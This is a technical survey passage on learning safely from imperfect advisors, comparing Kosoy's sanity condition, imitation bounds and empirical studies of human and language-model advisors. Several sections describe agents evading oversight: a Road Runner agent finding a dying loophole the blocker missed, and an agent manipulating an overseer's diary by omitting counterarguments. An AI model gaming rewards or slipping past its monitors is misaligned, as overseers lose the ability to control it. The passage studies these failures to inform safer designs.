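The value is the advisor's share of the best possible reward. Since only s1 has a reward, the value is also the share of discounted time that the advisor spends in s1. Multiplying the value by the probability of a gives the share of the advisor's record that shows the best behaviour, and the concentrability coefficient C\* is 1 divided by that share. The recoverability parameter u is the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the advisor acts from then on. Here the worst wrong action is always c.

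The wasteful advisor's value is 1/(1+0.9γ), which hardly changes with the horizon. The fallible advisor's value is (1−γ)/(1−0.999γ). It plays c after 1,000 steps on average, so it usually avoids the trap over a horizon of 100 steps but spends most of a horizon of 10,000 steps in it. It is by far the best of the four advisors over the short horizon, but its value over the long one is about a sixth of the wasteful advisor's. The two values are equal at a horizon of 900 steps, where one fatal step in a thousand lowers the value as much as nine wasted steps in ten.

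An advisor clearly worth matching on a short task can therefore be a bad choice for a longer one. Kosoy's sanity condition doesn't depend on the horizon, because it counts an action as safe only if the action loses no value in the limit of an endless task. But for the same reason, it rules out the fallible advisor even for a task of 100 steps.

### What the theorems promise

The wasteful advisor is sane for any ε below 0.1, and it is the only one of the four that Kosoy's main theorem covers. With its help, an agent with a suitable list of hypotheses can earn nearly all the available reward in a single run if the horizon is long enough. An agent that only matches this advisor earns 0.53. A learner like those Sekhari and colleagues study, which adopts the advisor's most likely action, earns slightly less than that because the most likely action is b.

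The same learner eventually earns the full reward at either horizon with the fallible advisor, whose most likely action is a, but it needs resets because it may fall into the trap during training. Matching the fallible advisor earns 0.91 or 0.09, depending on the horizon, and Kosoy's main theorem gives no guarantee here.

The idle advisor never plays a, so it isn't sane, and a learner can't discover from any record of its behaviour that a is better. It is sane relative to the policy of always playing b, for which Kosoy's weaker theorem guarantees a value of about 0.50. It is also the only one of the four advisors that always gives the same answer in the same state, as the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues require. Those algorithms also guarantee about 0.50. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, which relies on restarts, can achieve a higher value.

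The random advisor isn't worth matching, but it plays action a on a third of its steps in s1, so a learner that sees the rewards can find the best policy in a long enough record. The wasteful and fallible advisors also rank differently by coverage than by value. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, the fallible advisor has a far lower value than the wasteful one but better coverage, with a C\* of 11 rather than 19. While it remains in s1, the fallible advisor almost always plays action a, and a learner can use those steps if somebody keeps restarting the advisor.

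Much of the difference between these guarantees comes from resets. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments never stop exploring, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

That is fatal in a single run, so the theorems for that case require more prior knowledge. Kosoy's agent needs a correct hypothesis about both the environment and the advisor. The agents of Cohen and colleagues and of Plaut and colleagues don't need a model of the environment, but they do need a set of policies that includes the advisor's. The learner of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which uses data collected with restarts, needs neither.

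Only some of these learners can do much better than their advisor. To do so, a learner needs information about rewards and either resets or some way to tell which unfamiliar actions are safe. In Kosoy's theorem, the sane advisor provides the information about safety. Without that information, a cautious learner has to stay close to what the advisor does.

### Which conditions imply which

In this comparison, the advisor's policy stays fixed while the horizon H grows. "Rational" here means that the advisor meets the exponential condition from *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with β growing faster than H^(2/3).

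A rational advisor with a fixed policy is also sane. A ruinous action loses a share of the value that doesn't shrink, so the probability that rationality permits for it tends to zero as β grows. Since a fixed policy's probabilities don't change, it must give the action probability exactly zero. The policy's most likely action is optimal at every long horizon and, with |A| actions, has probability at least 1/|A|, so the advisor is sane for any ε below 1/|A|. The argument fails if the policy changes with the horizon, because the advisor can then give a ruinous action a tiny probability that never reaches zero.

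A sane advisor in a finite process has a finite C\*. In every state that an optimal policy visits, the advisor takes the optimal action with probability above ε, so it sometimes follows that policy to any state the policy reaches. But C\* can be very large. Suppose a ten-digit code opens a room with a reward of 1 per step, and a wrong digit sends the agent back to the start of the code. An advisor that types random digits is sane, because no mistake does lasting harm. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, its C\* is over ten million.

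All the other implications fail. In the table, "earns half" means the advisor earns at least half of the best possible reward at both horizons, "bounded u" means u stays below some fixed number however long the task is, and "covers" means C\* is finite at every horizon.

| If the advisor… | is it rational? | is it sane? | does it earn half? | is its u bounded? | does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
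| is rational | – | yes | no: ten levers | no: a 0.6, b 0.4 | yes |
| is sane | no: wasteful | – | no: ten levers | no: wasteful | yes |
| earns half | no: idle | no: idle | – | no: idle | no: idle |
| has a bounded u | no: random | no: random | no: random | – | no: always c |
| covers | no: random | no: random | no: random | no: wasteful | – |

In the ten-lever counterexample, the advisor faces a bandit problem where only one lever gives a reward. It pulls that lever 11% of the time and each of the others slightly less often. Its most frequent action is the right one and its mistakes do no lasting harm, but its average reward is only 0.11 per step.

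We can learn little about an advisor from a bounded u alone. u is at most 2 for the random advisor, stays below 1,000 for the fallible advisor, and is 0 for an advisor that always plays c. If an advisor keeps earning a fixed share of the reward, its u can be bounded only if no single action leads from where it earns that reward into a trap. DAgger can therefore have both a strong guarantee and a good advisor only in a forgiving environment.

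### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

Kosoy's test lets the agent take an action on its own if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor a positive probability of taking that action, even one as small as 0.001. This does no harm with a sane advisor, but it can be disastrous with the fallible one.

Suppose the agent gives probability ½ to each of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and H1 is true. Under H1, the three actions work as described, and the advisor plays a with probability 0.999 and c with probability 0.001. Under H2, a and c swap roles in both the environment and the advisor's policy, so c is the good action and a leads to the trap. The advisor is fallible under both hypotheses.

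The advisor might play either action under either hypothesis, so the test lets the agent take either one without asking. The agent draws a hypothesis at random. If it draws H1, it plays a, stays in s1 and learns that H1 is true. If it draws H2, it plays c and falls into the trap. Its chance of ruin on the first step is 50%, which is 500 times the advisor's.

An agent that delegated once and then repeated the advisor's action would have a 99.9% chance of earning the full reward at any horizon. Kosoy's agent earns about half the full reward. That is much less than the advisor earns over 100 steps, but more than the advisor earns over 10,000, because the advisor will almost certainly have played c by then.

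In this example, the agent knows that the advisor might make a fatal mistake. Wrongly believing that the advisor is sane can be just as dangerous. Suppose the advisor is a driver who waits at 999 out of 1,000 red lights and runs the other one. Waiting delays the driver slightly, and running a light has a 1% chance of causing a fatal crash. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, running lights is harmless and the driver does it once in a thousand times. In the second, it is dangerous and the driver never does it.

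Whenever the agent wants to run a red light, it delegates, because the driver would never run one under the second hypothesis. Each time the driver waits, the odds shift towards danger by only 0.1%. If the agent drops a hypothesis once its probability is below 2.5%, the driver must wait about 3,660 times before the agent rules out that running lights is harmless. The chance that the driver runs at least one light before then is about 97%. If the car survives, the agent concludes that running lights is harmless, since it believes that the driver would otherwise never have done it. From then on it runs every red light, which raises the risk per light from the driver's one in 100,000 to one in 100.

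Cohen and Hutter's guarantee about actions the advisor would never take has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover an action the advisor takes once in a thousand times. Their main safety theorem is more useful here, because it depends on what has already happened. If one raises all the rewards slightly above zero, as the theorem requires, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not play c before the advisor does. Almost all the danger then comes from delegating to the advisor, who has a 0.1% chance of playing c each time, and Cohen and Hutter don't bound the number of delegations.

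### Graded conditions and their cost

The obvious remedy is to make the limit on an action's probability depend on how much harm the action does. Kosoy has sketched a version of sanity along these lines. Some optimal action must have a probability of at least ε, and every action must satisfy

υ(a | h) ≤ exp(−β · L(h, a)),

where L is the share of the total value that the action loses. The wasteful advisor still passes if β is below about a tenth of the horizon, because b loses only about 1/H of the value. For the fallible advisor, c loses nearly everything, so β can't be larger than about 7.

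That is far too small for the theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If β is H^(2/3), for example, then at a horizon of 100 steps the advisor may play c about once for every two billion times it plays its favourite action. At 10,000 steps, the limit is about once in 10²⁰². Although the condition is graded, it allows ruinous mistakes hardly more often than sanity does.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable for long tasks, because a fixed policy with a fixed chance of entering a trap always has linear regret.

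The inverse setting also needs many more delegations, on the order of H^(2/3) compared with H^(1/4) for a sane advisor whose agent sees the rewards. For a horizon of a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of about 32, leaving out constants. In an example from Kosoy's comments on *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one action leads to a trap, another earns nothing and a third earns 1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It delegates on the order of H^(2/3) times and then repeats the advisor's most frequent choice forever. It needs that many delegations because the advisor may prefer the good action to the useless one by a factor of only about 1 + H^(−1/3), or 1% for a million steps, and detecting such a slight preference takes on the order of 10,000 observations. Kosoy adds that one could penalize the agent for each delegation and that the proof would be easy to adjust.

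So most of these questions are for finding out which safe action is best. An agent that sees its rewards can work this out itself, and it may be able to tolerate rare mistakes by the advisor while asking far fewer questions. Suppose it takes an action without asking only if every hypothesis on its list puts the advisor's probability of taking that action above a cut-off, such as 0.01. The advisor then has to take the best action with a probability clearly above the cut-off, and any ruinous action with a probability below it.

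With this test, the agent in the two-hypothesis example delegates on its first step. If the advisor plays a, the probability of H2 falls to 0.1%, and the agent drops H2 and plays a from then on. Its total chance of ruin is 0.1%. The revised condition would also stop the other agent from learning to run red lights. The driver would run them more than 1% of the time if doing so were harmless and therefore best, but might still run them occasionally if it were dangerous, so seeing the driver run one once would not prove that it is safe.

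If the cut-off is well below ε, each delegation should still be informative, as Kosoy's proof requires, because the advisor's choice still helps distinguish hypotheses under which an action is common from those under which it is rare. The number of delegations would then remain of order H^(1/4), and each would add the advisor's chance of a ruinous mistake. For a horizon of 10¹² steps, there would be about 1,000 delegations, again ignoring constants. An advisor with a fatal error rate of one in a million would add a risk of 0.1%, while the fallible advisor would add 63%. This argument is only a sketch, and the constants could be large. But it suggests that the fatal error rate needs to be small compared with 1 divided by the number of delegations, which is far less demanding than an exponential limit.

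No cut-off helps if the advisor takes the best action as rarely as a ruinous one. Kosoy's theorem about dangerous states allows a small rate of ruinous mistakes, but it doesn't cover the fallible advisor either. It assumes that the agent can reach a state where the danger is over, and the three-action process has no such state.

### Keeping the learner close to the advisor

A designer can limit how far the learner departs from the advisor instead of asking more of the advisor. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* does this with quantilization, which it credits to Taylor (2015). The designer assumes that an unknown cost has an expected value of at most 1 under some reference behaviour, such as the choices people make. The agent then pursues its reward while limiting how large the cost could be. In an MDP, the unknown cost becomes an unknown penalty in the reward, and the paper gives a polynomial-time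 algorithm for computing the resulting policy.

The simplest limit of this kind allows the learner to take each action at most k times as often as the advisor does. With the fallible advisor, k = 1.002 lets the learner take action a every time. With the wasteful advisor, k = 2 raises the probability of a only from 0.1 to 0.2 and the value from 0.53 to 0.56. The learner needs k = 10 to take a every time, and that would also let it take a ruinous action up to ten times as often as the advisor, if the advisor ever took one. The idle advisor never takes a, so no value of k helps. A tight limit therefore works well with an advisor that is usually right, but with a wasteful advisor the learner misses most of what Kosoy's agent gains.

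The choice of distance measure also matters. Suppose the learner plays c 1% of the time, ten times as often as the fallible advisor, and otherwise plays a. The largest ratio between their probabilities is 10, but the KL divergence of the learner's choices from the advisor's is only 0.014 per step. A limit on KL divergence would therefore barely restrict a tenfold increase in the chance of ruin. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that an agent could use to compromise between imitating and maximizing, with the quantilizer as a special case. Kosoy has suggested using this family for delegation. If the advisor loses long-run value only slowly, a learner that stays close enough to it should also lose value slowly.

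In practice, the learner usually stays close to a model of the advisor. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that if this model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, a limit on KL divergence no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. The two-hypothesis example shows one way this can go wrong. Before the agent has asked anything, its average prediction gives a and c a probability of ½ each, so if it plays c half the time, it follows its model of the advisor perfectly.

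### The case for only matching the advisor

At k = 1, the learner never takes an action more often than the advisor does, so it can only imitate and can't make the advisor's rare mistakes common. Kosoy's condition therefore seems to be strict because the learner is meant to outperform the advisor.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues comes close to this. In the two-hypothesis example, the lowest probability its models assign is 0.001 for both a and c, so it plays each with probability 0.001 and delegates the other 99.8% of first steps. Its chance of playing c, including when the advisor acts for it, is 0.2%, compared with 50% for Kosoy's agent. If it ignores models less than one ten-thousandth as probable as the best one, it drops H2 after the advisor has played a twice, then acts alone at the advisor's own error rate. Over 100 steps, its chance of falling into the trap is about 9.7%, compared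 with 9.5% for the advisor.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such ratios matter more than differences in average loss. People arrange the world so that devastating events are very unlikely, so raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than raising it from 1% to 2%. Their bound on the KL divergence between the histories that the imitator and the advisor produce has a suitable direction, because it allows for events that only the advisor would cause but not those that only the imitator would cause. The bound grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the divergence per step tends to zero.

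This is a good argument for imitation when the advisor is already safe enough for the whole task. But the numbers in the example are much better than anything the general theorem guarantees, and an imitator cannot correct its advisor's mistakes. An imitator of the fallible advisor keeps playing c once in a thousand steps, even if it can observe that every other action gives more reward. Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about one in 22,000, the same as the advisor's.

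## Whether real advisors meet the conditions and how one could tell

A theorem about sane advisors is useful only if someone can find a sane advisor. Critics of Kosoy's work doubt that people qualify, especially in situations the agent has created that people don't understand. In experiments with human and artificial advisors, researchers have measured several kinds of error but have rarely measured ruinous ones. Even a perfect record would be limited evidence that an advisor is sane.

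### Plans the advisor doesn't understand

In an online exchange, one commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should assume that an advisor can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take optimal ones. The commenter argued that such an advisor would need to understand much of the agent's decision-making, including its model of the world. For example, an agent partway through building a nuclear reactor might delegate the next step to someone who doesn't know how reactors work. This person may act sensibly when left alone and still do something disastrous here.

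Shah raised a similar case. An agent that wants to make paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything around it into paperclips.

Kosoy accepts that even an agent that behaved exactly like the advisor would keep its reasoning to itself, so the advisor couldn't take over halfway and carry on with the same plan. To fix this, Kosoy proposes that the advisor write its reasoning in a diary and act on a complicated plan only after explaining it there. An agent that may do only what the advisor might do must then explain its plans too, in words the advisor could have written and would find convincing. Since the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, neither would the agent. The commenter objected that this amounts to requiring transparency. Kosoy answered that the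 transparency would follow from the way the agent learns, given the mild assumption that there is a diary and that writing in it has no side effects.

This answers the simplest form of the objection. Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to be sane in every state, but an agent that takes only actions the advisor might take can reach only states the advisor could have reached alone. For example, the advisor doesn't need to know anything about reactors if it would never start building one.

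An advisor could reach many states that it almost certainly never will. Suppose a plan has 30 steps, and the advisor would take each step with probability 0.1 once it had taken the previous ones. The advisor would complete the plan about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Kosoy's agent may carry out the plan straight away, because every step passes the agent's test. The advisor then has to act safely at the end of a path it would practically never have taken. Kosoy's theorem about corrupt states doesn't help, because it requires that no action the advisor might take ever leads to a state where the advisor is unreliable.

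The diary has the same weakness. Kosoy points out that the agent could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it. Kosoy thinks the diary doesn't protect well enough against manipulation and hopes to strengthen it with ideas from debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Shah welcomed that direction.

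Kosoy's reply also holds only if the advisor never takes a step it doesn't understand. But people sometimes press unfamiliar buttons out of haste, curiosity or trust in the machine. The critics are right that the whole argument depends on the advisor's caution, and how cautious people are is an empirical question.

### A person who blocks catastrophes

In an early experiment, reported in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human overseer watched every frame of an Atari game that had been slowed down for the purpose. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the overseer's decisions took over the blocking, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

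The researchers, two of whom served as overseers, decided what counted as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. They chose events that a last-moment action could prevent, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

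An earlier version of the Road Runner network had done much worse. The game has a loophole that lets a player score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the network failed to block this because the position looked so different from others. They then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for mistakes in the human labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

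The failure resembles the reactor example. The agent had an incentive to find situations that the overseers' decisions didn't cover, and millions of frames in which to find one. The overseers also made mistakes that mattered, even though they only had to recognise an obvious danger.

Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them never stopped completely. An agent that had mastered Pong kept forgetting the danger as it learned, and its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

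Saunders and colleagues estimate how long the overseer must work by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the network. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimate that the overseer would have to work for a year or more.

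### Teachers of known quality

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) saved a driving program at different stages of its training to get advisors of high, medium and low performance. Each advisor supervised a student program in a driving simulator, with 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing.

In some earlier methods, the teacher takes control whenever the student acts differently. If a cautious teacher always stays behind a slow car, the student can never learn to overtake. Xue and colleagues instead let the teacher intervene only if

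V(s) − Q(s, student's action) > ε,

where V and Q are the values when the teacher drives from then on. The teacher also intervenes if several estimates of these values disagree too much, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

If the value estimates are correct, the teacher and student together earn at most ε/(1−γ) less than the teacher alone. In the driving experiments, ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, so this limit is 120, or six times the bonus for reaching the destination. This is a loose guarantee, but the students did much better than it requires. They reached a similar level of performance within 200,000 steps, whichever of the three teachers they had. Students trained with two earlier methods did much worse under the medium and low teachers.

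Xue and colleagues' safety guarantee depends on the teacher's performance, although they describe it as unaffected. Their upper bound on crashes and lane departures during training is the teacher's total plus an added amount, so the bound is weak if the teacher crashes often. The method also needs observable rewards and 50,000 steps of the teacher driving, with some random noise, to estimate the values. The results are good evidence that a learner can outperform a mediocre advisor in a simulator, but they don't show that it could do so in a single run where it can't recover from a crash.

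### How often people err

To measure people's errors directly, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They could take over whenever the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, and they controlled it for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded.

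The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its values to score the human actions. Since the only reward comes at the goal, an action that leads there in n steps has a value proportional to γⁿ. Taking the logarithm therefore turns values into numbers of steps. The score is

(steps to the goal after the human's action) / (steps to the goal after the reference policy's action),

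so 1 is as good as the reference and higher is worse.

Human corrections scored 3.16 on average, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations. Of all the periods of human control, 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from the goal than before. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

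These people would be poor models to copy, but the figures don't show that they were unsafe. Moving away from the goal in a task like this usually adds a few steps, and Kosoy's safety condition permits any delay that becomes negligible over a long task. The scores also depend on a trained reference policy, so a person who grasps an object from the right may get a bad score because that policy learned to grasp it from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute a similar gap between people's corrections and the robot's final behaviour to such differences in strategy.

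The timing of the interventions is more worrying, because people tended to take over after progress had stalled, not in response to a single bad action. Intervening then can still help a robot that has dropped something, but it is too late for one that has entered a trap. The interventions were also hard to predict. The best of three models identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. Kosoy's agent and the imitator of Cohen and colleagues both need a correct model of their advisor, though they have to predict what an advisor does when asked, not when a person will step in.

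A learner that sees rewards can tolerate such advisors better than one that copies them. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compares a skilled and an unskilled operator correcting a robot on the Push-T task. A variant of DAgger averaged a success rate of 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its confidence range fell as low as 40%. A method that also uses reinforcement learning stayed at around 74%. These numbers are rough because there was only one training run per operator, but they are consistent with the theory.

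People may be better at judging behaviour than at producing it, as Kosoy's diary requires. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared examples of a learner's behaviour and said which they preferred. Their preferences disagreed with the true reward 12.8% of the time when they compared pairs and 10.8% when they used a tool for comparing groups, though the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. Telling two mediocre attempts apart may well be harder than recognising a disaster. But both error rates are far above the limit in Kosoy's combination-lock example, where the advisor may approve a wrong 40-digit code only about once in a hundred million times.

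Many other studies set the quality of the advice instead of measuring it. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), a learner without advice earned a total reward of about 698. With one person's advice on about 5% of the states, it earned 8,051 at zero uncertainty and 1,109 at an uncertainty of 0.8. With an artificial advisor covering 20% of the states, also at 0.8, it earned 524, less than with no advice. These results show how sensitive a learner is to doubtful advice, but not how often real people give bad advice.

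### Language models as advisors

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested two small language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as advisors in simple navigation tasks. The learner never asked for advice, always asked, or asked only when a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeded the cost. Each result is an average over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

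| Task and advisor | Never ask | Always ask | Ask selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5 billion | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| GoToObj, 7 billion | 0.093 | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5 billion | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| GoToLocal, 7 billion | 0.124 | 0.061 | 0.117 |

Always asking means following the advisor at nearly every step, so that column roughly shows the advisor's own performance. Neither model performed well enough on either task to be worth matching. On GoToObj, selective advice still helped the learner, with about 80 questions per run instead of 3,400. But a learner that asked the same number of questions early in training did about as well, so there is no evidence that the selective learner chose better moments to ask. On GoToLocal, selective advice made no significant difference. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so these results are little guide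 to how the best models would perform as advisors.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes advice from a language model that made an agent alternate between the same few actions or walk in a circle. Walking in circles does no lasting harm, so such an advisor could satisfy Kosoy's safety condition. But if it never takes the action that breaks the loop, it fails the optimality condition and doesn't cover good behaviour either. A learner that explores can make up for this. The researchers wrote three advice policies to imitate the range of quality they had seen, and on two of their tasks the learner reached similar rewards under all three within a million steps.

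### What a clean record can establish

People in these experiments could undo mistakes or start again, so the experiments mostly measured wasted effort and poor judgement. To apply a theorem about irreversible environments, we need to know how often an advisor does something ruinous, and the obvious evidence is a long record without a disaster.

Suppose an advisor makes a ruinous decision with probability p each time, independently. The chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1−p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is approximately ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. If p were any higher, a record with no ruinous decisions would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. So 3,000 decisions without a ruinous one show, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 0.001. Showing that p is at most one in a million takes three million such decisions, which is nearly three years of eight-hour days at one decision every ten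 seconds. If the record contains one ruinous decision, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Kosoy's safety condition requires the advisor to have zero probability of taking a ruinous action. If the advisor acts partly at random, no record of safe decisions can confirm this, however long, though a single disaster would refute it. One could build the advisor's controls so that the ruinous action is impossible, but anyone who knows which action to block could block it for the agent too.

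An advisor that always gives the same answer in the same state is an exception, because one question per state is enough to learn what it does there. But such an advisor takes each action in a given state either always or never, so under Kosoy's optimality condition it is sane only if it takes a best action in every state. Most real tasks also have too many states to check.

A small positive error rate may be enough if the agent asks rarely, as in the modified test with a cut-off sketched earlier. If the agent delegates K times, the advisor adds a risk of at most about Kp. Keeping this risk to at most 1% requires 3K/n ≤ 0.01, so someone must observe at least 300 clean decisions for each one the agent will later request. For 1,000 delegations, that is 300,000 decisions, which is a lot but not impossible. An imitator that makes errors at the advisor's rate throughout the task would need a clean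 record 300 times as long as the task.

### When the record misleads

The 3/n rule assumes that the decisions are independent. Suppose 3,000 decisions come from 30 working days, and on a bad day the advisor gets everything wrong. Then there are only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Shihab and colleagues note that repeated calls to a language model with the same prompt tend to reproduce a single error, so asking the same question 3,000 times may provide little more evidence than asking it once.

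The test decisions must also come from the kinds of situations in which the agent will ask for advice. Suppose an advisor always makes a fatal mistake in one kind of situation, which accounts for one in 10,000 decisions during the test. The advisor has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 test decisions without a disaster. But an agent that delegates when it is unsure may ask about this kind of situation far more often. If one request in 100 concerns it, the chance of a disaster within 1,000 requests is over 99.99%.

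If no kind of situation is more than k times as common among the agent's requests as in the test, the bound becomes 3k/n. In the example, k is at least 100, so 3,000 clean decisions support a rate of 10% at best. The dispute about reactors is hard to settle by watching people at work, because the critics are concerned with situations that arise only when the agent is there, and for these k may be enormous or infinite. A better test would have the advisor answer the agent's own requests in a simulator, but the simulator would have to reproduce those situations.

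Finally, someone has to recognise a ruinous decision. Saunders and colleagues made this easy by choosing catastrophes that were immediately visible. If the damage appears only years later, an advisor's record can look clean because nobody has noticed the mistake yet.

### Estimating the other conditions

The easiest condition to check is whether an advisor is worth matching, because this only requires letting it do the task and adding up the reward. If the total for each episode lies between 0 and 1, then after m independent episodes the true average is, with 95% confidence, no more than √(ln 20 / (2m)) below the observed one, which is 0.1 for 150 episodes. The episodes must be as long as the real task, because the fallible advisor described earlier would pass a short test but fail a long one. For a task that happens only once, this again requires a simulator or a series of comparable tasks.

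Checking how often the advisor acts optimally is harder, because one has to know the best action. With a good reference policy, this is simple to test in a single state. If the advisor takes the best action 20 times out of 100, one can be 95% confident that its probability of doing so is at least about 0.14. But Kosoy's condition applies to every state, and an advisor can do well on average while never taking the best action in a few states. Having a reliable reference policy also usually means the task has already been solved, so this test is mainly useful for studying the kind of person or model one hopes to use as an advisor elsewhere.

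One can test recoverability by letting the advisor take over after a wrong action and comparing the reward with what it earns when it acts throughout. The value estimates of Xue and colleagues serve the same purpose. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen handovers loses more than five steps of reward, then probably fewer than 0.1% of all handovers would. However, sampling can prove that u is large but not that it is small, because u is the largest possible loss, and a single untested mistake from which the advisor cannot recover can make it as large as the length of the task.

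One can estimate coverage by comparing how often the advisor and a good policy visit the same states and take the same actions. If a good policy takes some action 1% of the time and that action is missing from 3,000 independent entries in the advisor's record, the advisor probably takes it less than 0.1% of the time, which would make C\* at least 10 and possibly infinite. If rewards identify success, one can estimate the coverage of whole sequences without a good policy for comparison. For example, if an advisor succeeds in 5 of 1,000 attempts at a particular question, one would estimate that Best-of-N needs about 200 draws on that question.

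Several theorems also require a list of possible models of the advisor that includes the correct one. To test a list, one can fit its models to part of the advisor's record and see how well they predict the rest. Systematic errors show that the list is incomplete, but accurate predictions in ordinary situations provide little evidence about what the advisor would do in unusual, dangerous ones.
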